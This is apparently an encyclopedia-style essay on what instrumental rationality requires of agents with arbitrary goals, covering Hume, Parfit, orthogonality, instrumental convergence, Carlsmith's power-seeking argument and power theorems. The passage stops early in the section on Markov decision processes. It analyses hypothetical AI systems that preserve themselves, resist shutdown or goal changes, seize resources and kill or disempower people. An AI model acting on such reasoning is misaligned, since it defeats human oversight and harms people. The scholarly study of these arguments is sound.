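# What instrumental rationality alone requires of agents with arbitrary goals

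## Means, ends and the idea of an agent with arbitrary goals

Instrumental rationality is skill at choosing suitable means to one's ends, given what one believes. A person who decides to give up smoking shows this skill by no longer buying cigarettes and spending less time around smokers, and fails to show it by changing nothing. Nearly every philosopher who writes on practical reason counts this skill as part of it, but they disagree about how much it settles. An agent's ends might be health, revenge, or a complete count of the sand on a beach. Does this skill alone give agents with such different ends anything in common to pursue, or any reason to treat one another well?

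### Final and instrumental goals

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to achieve a final goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives the example of a man whose sister has pneumonia. He wants to give her penicillin and he wants her to live, and English uses the same verb for both. If he came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, he would try to keep it away from her, but he would still want her to live whatever he learned about the drug. This suggests that we can identify an agent's instrumental goals by changing its beliefs about what leads to what, holding the rest fixed, and seeing which of its wants change.

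A final goal need not override everything else. If curing the sister would destroy the Earth, the brother would withhold the drug and grieve, because he cares about other things too. Agents also need not share even the most familiar final goals. People usually value their own survival partly for its own sake, but Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that an artificial agent could place no final value on survival and still care about it as a means.

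### The means-end requirement

Philosophers usually state the central rule of instrumental rationality for cases where the agent believes a means is necessary. Under this rule, an agent that intends an end and believes it will achieve that end only by taking a certain means must take the means, give up the end or revise the belief.

The rule applies only to what an agent intends, not to everything the agent wants. Way (2012), in *Instrumental Rationality*, describes someone who wants to finish a paper tonight and also wants to see a film on its last showing. It is not irrational to want both, even though one wish will go unmet, but it would be irrational to intend both. The rule also covers only necessary means, so it does not require an agent to take the most efficient ones. Flying may be the best way from London to Paris, but a traveller with friends along a slower route can sensibly go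 by land.

An agent can break the rule without holding a false belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) retells John Broome's example of a man in a burning hotel who intends to live and knows that the window is the only way out, but sits on the sill singing until the flames reach him.

Broome and others apply the "ought" to a whole combination of attitudes and actions, a version philosophers call wide-scope. For example, a student ought not to intend to pass a class, believe that only cheating will do it and fail to cheat. He can comply by cheating, dropping the intention or dropping the belief. Under a simpler rule, that whoever intends an end ought to take the means he believes necessary, the student ought to cheat merely because he has formed the intention to pass. Way notes that the wide-scope version treats abandoning an awkward belief as equivalent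 to taking the means, and that its defenders have trouble saying why anyone should comply with it. Christine Korsgaard and Joseph Raz prefer a rule for ends that one ought to pursue, which requires judgement about ends from the start.

The wide-scope rule applies to every intention, whatever its content. Kant's doctor, who intends to cure a patient, and Kant's poisoner, who intends to kill a victim, break the rule in the same way if they are unwilling to do what they believe their goal requires.

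### Expected utility

The means-end requirement leaves most decisions open, because few means are strictly necessary and few are certain to work. Expected utility theory covers the rest. It represents how strongly an agent prefers each possible outcome by a number, the outcome's utility. The expected utility of an act is the average of these numbers over the act's possible outcomes, with each outcome counting in proportion to its probability:

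EU(act) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

A rational agent, on this theory, chooses an act for which the sum is highest.

Suppose an agent can either have 5 units of what it wants for certain or take a gamble with a 0.6 chance of 10 units and a 0.4 chance of nothing. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, compared with 5 for the sure thing, so the agent gambles. If the chance of winning were 0.5, the agent would be indifferent. If it were 0.4, the gamble would have an expected utility of 4, and the agent would take the sure 5.

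These figures assume that ten units are worth twice as much to the agent as five. For an agent who cares less about the later units, so that ten have a utility of only 8, the gamble is worth 4.8 and the sure five units are better. Both agents prefer ten units to five and five to none, but the comparison also depends on how strong those preferences are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* repeats a similar observation made by Daniel Bernoulli in 1738, that a rich man may reasonably pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000, but a pauper may not. The choice of scale is arbitrary, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes which act is best.

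Utility can measure anything, not just pleasure or money, and the preferences behind it need not be selfish, since a parent may prefer dying to letting a child die. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, describes the theory as an account of the appropriate means to one's ends, whatever they are. Some theorists read it instead as an account of what it is to have coherent preferences at all. Even on this reading, the theory rules out no single end, only certain combinations of preferences, such as preferring *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*.

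### One set of facts, three agents

Three hypothetical machines face the same choice on an island, one at a time. Each can book a mechanical digger for a guaranteed five hours, enter a draw that gives it the digger for ten hours with probability 0.6 and not at all with probability 0.4, or press its own off switch.

The sand counter, an example from Bostrom, has only one final goal, which is to count grains of sand. Each hour with the digger gives it one more batch to count. The tree planter wants trees in the ground, and each hour with the digger lets it plant one more row. The shutdown seeker wants only to be off, so it gains nothing by digging. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building real systems with that goal.

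| Option | Sand counter | Tree planter | Shutdown seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book five hours | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Enter the draw | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Press the switch | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The numbers are expected utilities and can be compared only within a column, so a 6 for the counter is not six times a 1 for the shutdown seeker. The probabilities, the effects of each act and the rule of choice are the same for all three machines, and only the utilities differ. The counter and the planter have unrelated final goals, yet both enter the draw and leave the switch alone, while the shutdown seeker presses the switch at once.

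That agreement between counter and planter depends on the facts as well as on the goals. Suppose a newer machine would take over when the planter is switched off, and would plant twelve rows. The planter does not mind who plants the trees, so it now does best to press the switch, at 12 against 6. A counter that wants to do the counting itself would not press its switch. Or suppose that somebody locks the switches away and gives the key only to a machine that has dug for ten hours. Now the shutdown seeker enters the draw too, because the draw gives it a 0.6 chance of the key and the five-hour booking gives it no chance. Goldstein and Robinson's proposal relies on a similar arrangement, in which people place barriers between the system and its shutdown and remove them once it has done useful work.

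### The arbitrary agent

An arbitrary agent is an instrumentally rational agent whose final goals we assume nothing about. "Arbitrary" is used as in geometry, where a proof about an arbitrary triangle holds for all triangles because it relies only on properties they share. *Instrumental Divergence* (Gallow 2024) calls such an agent Sia. She is superintelligent, and her desires are wholly unknown. She might want more digits of pi, a sportswear logo on the face of the moon, or something that no English sentence could describe. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* starts from much the same assumption, that nothing in principle restricts what goals an intelligent agent may have.

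The claim that every rational agent avoids shutdown covers all possible goals, so the shutdown seeker alone refutes it. The weaker claim that most rational agents avoid shutdown is compatible with that counterexample, but anyone who makes it must explain how to count goals. Gallow treats Sia's desires as a random draw from all possible desires and asks whether, given *n* options, she has a better than one in *n* chance of choosing a particular one. He assumes nothing about what Sia wants, but he does have to specify the decision she faces and how likely she thinks each outcome is.

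### What an agent will do, what is rational and what it ought to do

English uses "should" to answer several separate questions. "The counter should have entered the draw by now" is a prediction. "Given what it wants, the counter should enter the draw" is a judgement about rationality. A rescue crew might also need the digger to reach people under a collapsed building. "The counter should leave the digger to the crew" is a moral judgement, and it can be true along with the other two, because the crew's need changes nothing in the counter's column of the table.

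A theory of what agents rationally ought to do can fail to predict what they actually do, because agents are not always rational. Expected utility theory, for example, often predicts human choices badly, but the Stanford entry on expected utility notes that this does not settle how people ought to choose. Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to act more as rationality requires, because they are more likely to recognise what would serve their goals. Knowing that something would be useful to an agent is also not enough to predict that the agent will pursue it. Gallow says that a billion dollars would help him pursue his ends, but that he is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire because he values the time it would take more than the money. Inferring an agent's goals from its conduct is no more reliable. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), which examines language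 models for signs of behaviour such as self-preservation, warns that such behaviour in a test does not establish that a model has a corresponding internal goal.

What is rational for someone to do can differ from what they ought to do, even where morality is not at issue. Someone who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes petrol for gin acts coherently in mixing the drink, though the facts give him no reason to drink it. The Stanford entry on instrumental rationality describes a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war and who knows which button will do it. Pressing the button coheres with everything he wants and believes. He ought to press it on theories that derive all reasons from desires, but presumably not on theories that derive reasons from what is independently valuable. Proponents of the two kinds of theory can agree completely about which act is instrumentally rational,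 while disagreeing about where reasons come from.

For this reason, a result about what agents will do, or about what it is rational for them to do, need not be a moral result. A proof that nearly every rational agent would enter the draw would not affect the strength of the rescue crew's claim to the digger. To reach a moral conclusion, one has to add and defend a further premise, such as that agents ought to do whatever serves their ends, or that whatever all rational agents pursue is good.

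### Why the question matters

For philosophers, the authority of morality is at stake. If instrumental rationality is the whole of practical rationality, Way observes, then being moral is rational only when it is a good means to one's ends, and it is easy to imagine cases where it is not. Kant thought reason requires more. A hypothetical imperative, such as "take the law school admission test if you intend to study law", does not apply to anyone without that intention, but a categorical imperative, such as "help the person drowning nearby", applies whatever one's ends are. Philippa Foot replied that a rule can apply to people regardless of their ends, as rules of etiquette do, without giving them any reason to comply. If morality binds anyone who can reason, it must also bind agents with arbitrary goals, such as the sand counter.

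AI researchers have the more practical concern of predicting the behaviour of a system whose goals they do not know. Bostrom writes that they may be able to do so if the designers succeeded in giving the system a particular goal, or if the system is a copy of a human mind and has inherited human motives. Where neither holds, they can still ask which instrumental goals would serve a wide range of final goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) note that much of the argument that a superintelligent system might destroy humanity rests on this last kind of prediction, and they contest part of that argument.

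Writers disagree widely about what instrumental rationality alone requires of agents with arbitrary goals. Some think it gives agents no goals in common. They draw on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals are likely to pursue some of the same instrumental goals, such as survival and resources. Critics reply that we can infer little from these common means about what agents will actually do. A few writers have proposed that everyone adopt the common means as final values. David Gauthier argued that rational choice itself leads to moral constraint, and constitutivists hold that some norms bind every agent simply because they are part of what it is to be an agent. Others think that instrumental rationality is incomplete without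 judgement about which ends are worth having.

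## The view that instrumental reason gives agents no goals in common

### Hume on reason and the passions

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume wrote that it is "not contrary to reason" to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger. He argued that we use reason to discover what is true or false, either by comparing ideas, as in arithmetic, or by learning from experience what causes what, and that only something that represents the world can be true or false. The belief that a bridge is safe represents the bridge, and it is false if the timbers are rotten. A passion, Hume's word for a desire or emotion, represents nothing. Being angry, like being thirsty, involves no claim about the world, so reason cannot show anger to be false.

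Hume acknowledged that people call a passion unreasonable in two cases. Someone may fear a burglar who does not exist, or may choose a means that will not work because he is wrong about causes. Hume thought that, strictly speaking, the belief is at fault in both cases. For example, a man who mistakes the noise of a cat for a burglar stops being afraid when he learns what made the noise.

Hume wrote in the same passage that it is not contrary to reason, either, to choose one's own total ruin to spare a stranger the least uneasiness. He was not recommending selfishness or the destruction of the world. He held that moral judgement comes from sentiments that human beings largely share. Elsewhere in the *Treatise* he says that if he saw a stranger asleep in a field, about to be trampled by horses, he would run at once to help. He could condemn someone who preferred the end of the world to a scratch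 without finding any mistake in that person's reasoning. But the sympathy behind the condemnation is a fact about human nature, and it gives no reason to expect the same response from the sand counter.

*The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* notes that philosophers once commonly took instrumental rationality to be the whole of practical rationality, and that they often attribute this view to Hume. The attribution is doubtful. Broome's man in the burning hotel has no false belief, so Hume's argument gives no grounds for criticizing him. The modern view keeps Hume's claim that reason does not judge ends, but adds a requirement to take suitable means, which his argument does not provide.

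### The ideally coherent Caligula

The philosopher Sharon Street reaches a conclusion close to Hume's, but she starts from value judgements, which can be mistaken. On her theory, metaethical constructivism, what people have reason to do depends on what follows from their own values and the non-evaluative facts. *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* (Greif, 2025) disputes the theory's claimed strengths. One of these is that the theory assumes no particular values and still allows agents to be wrong about what is normatively true for them. For example, a smoker who thinks she has most reason to keep smoking may be wrong if she cares far more about seeing her grandchildren grow up.

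The hardest case for such a theory is an agent whose values are appalling but perfectly coherent. *Constructing Ourselves as Moral Agents* (Barros 2019) credits the best-known example, the ideally coherent Caligula, to the philosopher Allan Gibbard. Caligula aims only to make others suffer. He knows every relevant fact, including what torture is like for his victims, and he makes no logical errors. The smoker's friends can appeal to her concern for her grandchildren, but Caligula has no other value that anyone could appeal to. Street's theory therefore implies that he has most reason to torture.

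Many philosophers think this implication refutes the theory. Street accepts it but argues that it is less absurd than it looks, partly by imagining such eccentrics in detail. A human tyrant almost certainly wants things besides cruelty, such as affection or a good name, which give him some reason to stop. An agent with no such wants would be much stranger than any tyrant in history, and our confidence about what human beings have reason to do may not extend to it. Accepting the implication also does not require anyone to tolerate Caligula, since other people's values give them strong reason to restrain him.

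Street also separates moral reasons from reasons overall. A reader commenting on the blogger exapologist's post *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home* (2013) notes that this would allow it to be true that Caligula is evil, whatever he or anyone else thinks, without giving him a reason to change. Some will find such condemnation empty, but the separation explains how someone can be sure that torture is wrong and still doubt that Caligula's reasoning contains a mistake.

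### Indifference to future Tuesdays

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit tried to show that a preference can be irrational even when it rests on no false belief. His example is a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday, although when Tuesday comes he minds the pain as much as anyone would. He knows that the pain on Tuesday will be worse, that he is the one who will suffer it, and that Tuesday is just a label in a conventional calendar.

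The man chooses well by the standard of his present preferences, so a theory that evaluates only means gives no grounds for criticizing him. Parfit thought that he is plainly irrational, and later developed this into a general argument, which the philosopher T. R. Edward sets out. The first premise is that someone who does not care about future agony still has a reason to avoid it. The second is that if people had reason only to satisfy their present desires, this person would have no such reason. It follows that people's reasons do not all come from their present desires. The argument depends mostly on the first premise, which someone who derives all reasons from desires can deny.

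Street's discussion of the Tuesday case makes that denial easier to accept. Richard Chappell summarises and criticises it in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). In one version of Street's case, the man's preferences change at midnight. On Monday he arranges to suffer the next day, and on Tuesday he tries to undo the arrangement. He resembles two people fighting over one body, which may be why he seems irrational. In the other version, the man, whom Street calls Indy, is still indifferent to his pain when Tuesday comes. He feels it with the detachment of a monk walking on hot coals. Indy is odd, but it is much less clear that he is irrational, because his Tuesday pains do not distress him.

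Chappell objects that Indy is no longer indifferent to Tuesdays as such, because his preferences track a difference in how the pain feels, which is an ordinary thing to care about. If he were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday by noticing that pain had stopped bothering him. To test the original idea, Chappell has Indy choose between two sessions on a machine that produces experiences. One gives him intense suffering on a Tuesday, with his usual detachment blocked, if necessary by making him believe it is Wednesday. The other gives him moderate suffering on a Wednesday. If Indy picks the Wednesday session, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he picks the Tuesday session, Chappell thinks, he looks as irrational as Parfit's man.

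This is a good objection to Street's way of removing the intuition, but it does not show that the man who picks the Tuesday session has made an error about means. He gets what he prefers and understands what he is getting. Parfit and Street can agree on that, but they disagree about whether there are reasons to care about agony that do not depend on already caring about it.

### The orthogonality thesis

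Bostrom cites the same Tuesday passage but takes no side on whether Parfit's man is fully rational. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so the man could be highly intelligent either way. The orthogonality thesis concerns intelligence in this narrow sense.

One objection to Bostrom's thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would acquire true moral beliefs, and that these beliefs would then motivate it. The objection fails if Hume was right that beliefs never motivate without a desire, but the thesis can hold even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have a standing desire strong enough to outweigh any motivation from its moral beliefs. It might also become extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs, or have a design so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire. Even if there are objective moral facts that motivate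 everyone who fully understands them, understanding them might require a faculty other than means-ends reasoning.

The words "more or less" in the thesis allow for exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an agent that urgently wants to be stupid is unlikely to stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns which agents are possible, so it does not imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligent system a goal of their choosing, or that all goals are equally likely to occur in practice.

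Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, concedes that the thesis is false taken literally and defends a narrower one, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided the goal is not unmanageably complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. A goal that would take five planets' worth of material to describe is too complex. The narrower thesis still allows impossible goals, since an intelligent agent could spend its time looking for a disproof of a basic law of logic.

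Armstrong's case begins with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reward-seeking agent, which works equally well with any reward signal. No computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong imagines an agent of similar power designing the best physically possible machine for pursuing its goal. If the designer could succeed, such a machine could exist, even though the designer itself could not. Anyone who denies this has to accept that, for some goals, a determined human society with a million years and enormous resources would still fail to build a system that pursues them efficiently.

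Armstrong then asks which agents people could build. Human motives range from those of saints to those of serial killers, and a copied human mind would keep its motives. Threats extend the range because someone with a gun to his head will work hard at whatever the gunman wants, without becoming less intelligent. A program could similarly contain one part that threatens and another that obeys.

Armstrong's argument about superintelligent systems relies partly on a thought experiment about an oracle, a system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. Suppose someone connects an oracle to a less capable system whose goal is to make paperclips. The second system queries the oracle about each available action and takes the one that would yield the most paperclips. Together they form a superintelligent paperclip maker. Someone who thinks that great intelligence forces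 an agent towards particular goals must therefore explain either why nobody could build the oracle or why nobody could use it this way. They must also explain why designers who foresaw this effect and wanted other goals would always fail to prevent it.

These arguments give stronger support to claims about which agents can exist than to claims about which agents people can build. Any reward signal will fit AIXI because its design has a separate place for one. Armstrong acknowledges that the thesis is trivially true of designs with a replaceable utility function and that neural networks are not built this way. The oracle argument assumes that skill at prediction does not depend on what the predictor cares about, which is close to the point in dispute. For agents that people could build, Armstrong says his arguments make the narrower thesis more likely but do not prove it. He sets out to prove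 a weaker claim about them, that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on final goals. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the thesis uses a narrower notion of intelligence than warnings about superintelligence require.

### Minds that no argument would move

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *No Universally Compelling Arguments* extends the point from goals to persuasion. A mind is a physical system, and an argument can change it only through the mechanism it has for responding to arguments. For any system that accepts an argument's conclusion, there could be another that hears the same argument and rejects it. Yudkowsky concludes that no argument, however good, would persuade every possible mind. There is therefore no proof of morality that would persuade the sand counter, Caligula and every other possible agent.

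For any moral claim, some possible mind would reject it, but it doesn't follow that nothing is objectively right. Some possible mind would also reject arithmetic, and few people conclude that arithmetic is true only for those who accept it. Moral realists, who believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, therefore have a good reason to reject the inference. Parfit (2017), in *Responses*, likens truths about reasons to truths of logic and mathematics, which nobody discovers by observing the natural world. The inference needs a further premise, such as that a moral truth must be able to move every agent that reasons well about means. Realists can reject that premise and say that Caligula has a reason to stop but fails to see it.

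Anti-realists can answer that the comparison with arithmetic is unfair, because any agent with goals has some use for arithmetic but may have no use for moral truth. A Caligula who could not count would have trouble keeping enough guards, whereas his indifference to morality does not keep him from getting anything he wants. This difference is real, but it concerns who has a motive to find the truth, and a truth can exist even if nobody has such a motive. For example, there is a fact about how many stones are on an uninhabited planet, even if the number is irrelevant to everyone's goals.

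Street also argues that if one community applies the word "good" to whatever relieves suffering and another applies it to whatever increases suffering, no standard independent of both communities' attitudes makes either use the right one. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) endorses the philosopher Timothy Williamson's reply that both communities might be stating truths that do not depend on anyone's mind. Whether a drug relieves suffering does not depend on what people call good; their usage determines only which property the word names. This reply allows what each community says to be objectively true, but it does not settle which of the two properties someone who understands both uses should pursue.

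She also asks how we could know an independent truth about what matters. If there is one, countless coherent eccentrics have missed it, and she compares believing that we have found it to believing, without checking the ticket, that we have won the lottery. Realists reply that this comparison treats every coherent outlook as roughly equally likely to be correct, and that someone who already has good grounds for thinking that agony is bad has no reason to give Caligula's outlook the same chance as their own. Street would say that those grounds are what is in question, and neither side has an argument here that the other must accept.

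The possible existence of Caligula does not refute moral realism, but realism does not show that he is impossible or that better planning would reform him. A realist who grants that Caligula reasons flawlessly about means must also grant that instrumental rationality alone will not give him decent ends.

### Different ends, similar means

Caligula and a doctor who runs a hospital have opposite aims, but both need money, loyal staff, accurate information and enough years of life to do their work. Armstrong accepts that agents with very different final goals would generally benefit from more power, more intelligence and the ability to cooperate. He compares these to John Rawls's primary goods, which are useful to a person whatever else he wants. They are still only means, and an agent skilled at cooperation would stop cooperating once it no longer served the agent's goals. Some goals would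 not be served by any of these means, and Gallow proves that for any two acts with different expected consequences, some possible desires favour one and others favour the other. A large majority of final goals could still call for the same means.

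## The view that most final goals call for the same means

### Hobbes on power and Rawls on primary goods

The idea that people with different aims need the same means is much older than artificial intelligence. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes defined a person's power as his "present means, to obtain some future apparent Good", whatever that good might be. He counted strength, prudence and eloquence as natural powers, and riches, reputation and friends as instruments for getting more, so power tends to grow faster the more of it someone has. He thought riches gave a man power only if he was generous, because they then won him friends and servants instead of attracting envy and making him a target.

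Hobbes thought all people have a "perpetual and restless desire of power after power", and he did not attribute it to greed alone. He argued that even someone content with moderate power cannot be sure of keeping it without acquiring more. This argument about means relies on a fact about the world, that what people have is insecure. Someone with secure supplies, such as a hermit with a reliable spring and a full larder, would have less reason to acquire more.

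Three centuries later, John Rawls used a similar idea in *A Theory of Justice* (revised edition, 1999) to compare people's positions in society without measuring their happiness or judging their plans. He compared their shares of primary goods, the things a rational person is supposed to want "whatever else he wants". His list consists of rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and a sense of one's own worth. In a preface written in 1990, Rawls admitted he had left unclear whether the list depended only on human psychology or also on a moral ideal of the person. He chose the second and described primary goods as what people need as free and equal citizens who cooperate over a complete life. On this account, the list does not follow from rationality alone, and a rational agent that is not a citizen, such as the sand counter, may have no use for several items on it.

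### Five common means

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) extended the idea to machines. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain drives, meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom, who built on this work, avoids the word because it suggests an urge. Most people file their tax returns because not filing would interfere with much else that they want, but nobody would call this a drive. Bostrom's own list consists of self-preservation, goal preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources.

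The argument for self-preservation is the simplest. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a talk on his paper, Omohundro imagined a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If someone switches it off, it will play no more games, so letting that happen is very bad by its own standard. This reason to avoid shutdown weakens when something else would pursue the goal equally well, as with the tree planter's replacement. Bostrom therefore expects that software agents able to copy themselves may care little about any particular copy, as long as their goals survive. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro agrees that losing one copy among many matters less, but thinks a system would usually still protect itself, because it can be surer of its own commitment to its goals than of any other system's.

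Omohundro also concludes that the chess robot would kill a roboticist who kept trying to unplug it, since nothing in its utility function counts against murder. The argument doesn't support this conclusion, because killing would also have to be the best way for the robot to keep playing. If the robot expected the police to dismantle it afterwards, it would do better to look for another way.

Goal preservation rests on similar reasoning. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it keeps them. If someone tried to make the chess robot value draughts as well, it would resist, because the change would lead it to play less chess. The argument applies only to final goals.

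Both writers allow exceptions, though Omohundro considers them rare. Potential partners may refuse to deal with an agent they cannot trust, so it might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let them verify the change. An agent under threat might acquire a desire to retaliate even when doing so leaves it worse off, to deter attack. A very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated one might accept altered goals to survive. In all these cases the agent's present goals favour the change, so the exceptions follow from the same means-end reasoning as the rule. Southan, Ward and Semler dispute the rule itself.

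Cognitive enhancement helps because an agent that reasons better and knows more tends to make better decisions. Decision theorists measure the value of information as the difference between the expected utility of an agent's best choice with it and without it. Suppose the sand counter could learn the result of the draw for the digger before choosing. It would enter if it was going to win and book the five hours if it was not, for an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8. Without the information it can expect only 6, so the information is worth 2 units. The tree planter would gain as much, but the shutdown seeker would gain nothing because it would press its switch either way.

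In this simple model, information never has negative value, but the model leaves out the resources needed to acquire and store it. An agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own. Bostrom's example from nature is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

Omohundro also expects self-improving systems to remove their irrationalities. An agent with circular preferences among three cities could waste all its resources travelling between them, and others could exploit it. Bostrom considers incoherent beliefs, which a clever bookmaker could use to guarantee the agent a loss. He finds no strong general reason to eliminate such beliefs, because an agent that expects to meet no such bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, loses little by keeping them.

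Better technology lets an agent get more of what it wants from the same inputs. The agent has to weigh this against the effort and resources needed to obtain the technology, learn to use it and fit it in with what it already has. Technology that helps one agent can also harm another. Handloom weavers, for example, may have had good instrumental reasons to oppose mechanised looms, which they expected to make their skills worthless. Even a world government might avoid inventions that would make rebellion easier.

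Resources are useful because almost any physical project takes matter, energy, space and time. Bostrom argues that even a modest goal can create an unlimited demand for them. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips can make them, then keep using resources to check the count. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if using resources has no downside for the agent and it cares about nothing else, it has no reason to stop. When resources are hard to acquire, or competitors already hold everything within reach, an agent may do better to use what it already has.

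In one experiment, simple AI agents with opposed goals learned to use the same means. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, describes how OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, yet both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps. Carlsmith cautions that the world was very simple and that the experimenters seem to have designed it to see whether tool use would emerge. The experiment is therefore more useful as an illustration of the reasoning than as evidence of how often it applies.

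### From what is useful to what agents pursue

Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence contains two claims. The first is that certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". The second, which he presents as an implication of the first, is that these things are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls the first claim Goal Realization and the second Goal Pursuit.

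The arguments for the five items mostly support Goal Realization. Bostrom gets from there to Goal Pursuit by expecting intelligent agents to recognise what would serve their goals. But they may still judge that the drawbacks of pursuing it outweigh the benefits, as in Gallow's example of a billion dollars and Thorstad's example of robbing a bank.

The arguments also rely on examples, and a "wide range" of goals could still be a small share of all possible goals. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares call the case intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical", and they and others have tried to prove formal versions of it. Even if both of Bostrom's claims are true, they support only general predictions. An observer might predict that a superintelligent agent would seek resources but not how, because it could find methods no human has thought of.

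### Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI

Carlsmith uses instrumental convergence in an argument that AI systems might permanently disempower humanity by 2070. The argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to predict what gaining power would achieve. He calls such a system misaligned if problems with its objectives lead it to behave in ways its designers did not intend. The argument has six premises, and convergence matters to only some of them.

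| Premise | What instrumental convergence contributes |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable. | Nothing |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them. | Nothing |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | A reason for the difficulty: if power helps with most objectives, many different flaws in a system's objectives could lead it to seek power |
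| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, causing damage of more than a trillion dollars. | The motive |
| This continues until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | A reason for the systems to resist correction, but not the ability to succeed |
| This loss of power is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential. | Nothing, since this is a judgement of value |

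Carlsmith estimates the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones are true, then multiplies these probabilities. His overall estimate was about 5% in April 2021 and more than 10% by May 2022.

Carlsmith's version of the convergence thesis is narrower than Bostrom's. It applies to a misaligned system that pursues a flawed objective by planning, and that understands what power would do for it. He thinks we should expect such a system, by default, to seek power in unintended ways in at least some circumstances. He reasons that power is useful "almost by definition", because an agent with more options is more likely to have one that leads to an outcome it prefers.

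He nevertheless treats the thesis as an empirical claim. If "power" means the ability to achieve one's objectives, then power is useful by definition. But it is a substantive claim that money, computing power and influence provide this ability in the real world, and another that a system will take this into account when it plans.

Carlsmith himself gives an example of a misaligned AI system that does not seek power. The system runs an electrical grid for two towns, and a flaw in its objectives makes it cut off one of them during certain storms. This could be very harmful, but the system is not trying to gain power over anyone or to stop people from replacing it. A far more capable version might plan carefully to supply only one town and still never consider seeking power, perhaps because its training had discouraged such plans. Carlsmith says it would be great news if this were easy to achieve,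 but he doubts that it would be. The system would have to understand that breaking into other computers would help, yet consistently leave that option out of its plans.

### Shared means and conflict

Agents that want the same means may come into conflict. Hobbes wrote that if two men want the same thing and cannot both have it, they become enemies. Suppose the sand counter and the tree planter arrive on the island together and find only one digger. Each wants it for itself, so satisfying one frustrates the other. An agent can also have reason to take things it cannot use. The hiders in OpenAI's experiment learned to lock away ramps they had no direct use for, because the seekers could use the ramps to get past the hiders' defences.

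An instrumentally rational agent does not favour peaceful ways of settling such conflicts for their own sake. Omohundro lists trade alongside manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways for a system to acquire what others have, and an agent that maximises expected utility chooses among them by the results it expects. Bostrom gives the example of a superintelligent agent that wants only to calculate digits of pi. It would destroy people as soon as it expected that doing so would let it calculate more digits. Omohundro concludes that people should build autonomous systems with cooperative goals and restrain them with laws.

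Rawls needed separate principles of justice because knowing what everyone wants does not determine who should have it. Under these principles, everyone has the same basic liberties, and some may have more income than others only if this also makes those who have least better off.

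## What the theorems about options and power prove

### A toy case

Suppose an agent stands at an entrance. It can press a switch that turns it off for good, or it can enter a room that leads to three places, A, B and C, and stay in one of them forever. There are thus four possible end states. We know nothing about the agent's goals, so we draw each end state's value independently from the same distribution. Each is equally likely to be the best, and three of the four can be reached only through the room. An agent that cares only about where it ends up therefore enters the room with probability 3/4, even though it places no special value on staying switched on.

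The figure depends on how we count the end states. If being off counted as three states, distinguished by what the agent leaves behind, the probability would fall to one half. The figure also depends on treating all the states alike, since the shutdown seeker would press the switch every time.

### Power in a Markov decision process

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved the best-known theorems of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, where AI systems learn from numerical rewards. A Markov decision process has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and probabilities of moving to each next state that depend only on the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest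 expected total reward.

Rewards that come later may count for less. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

total = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

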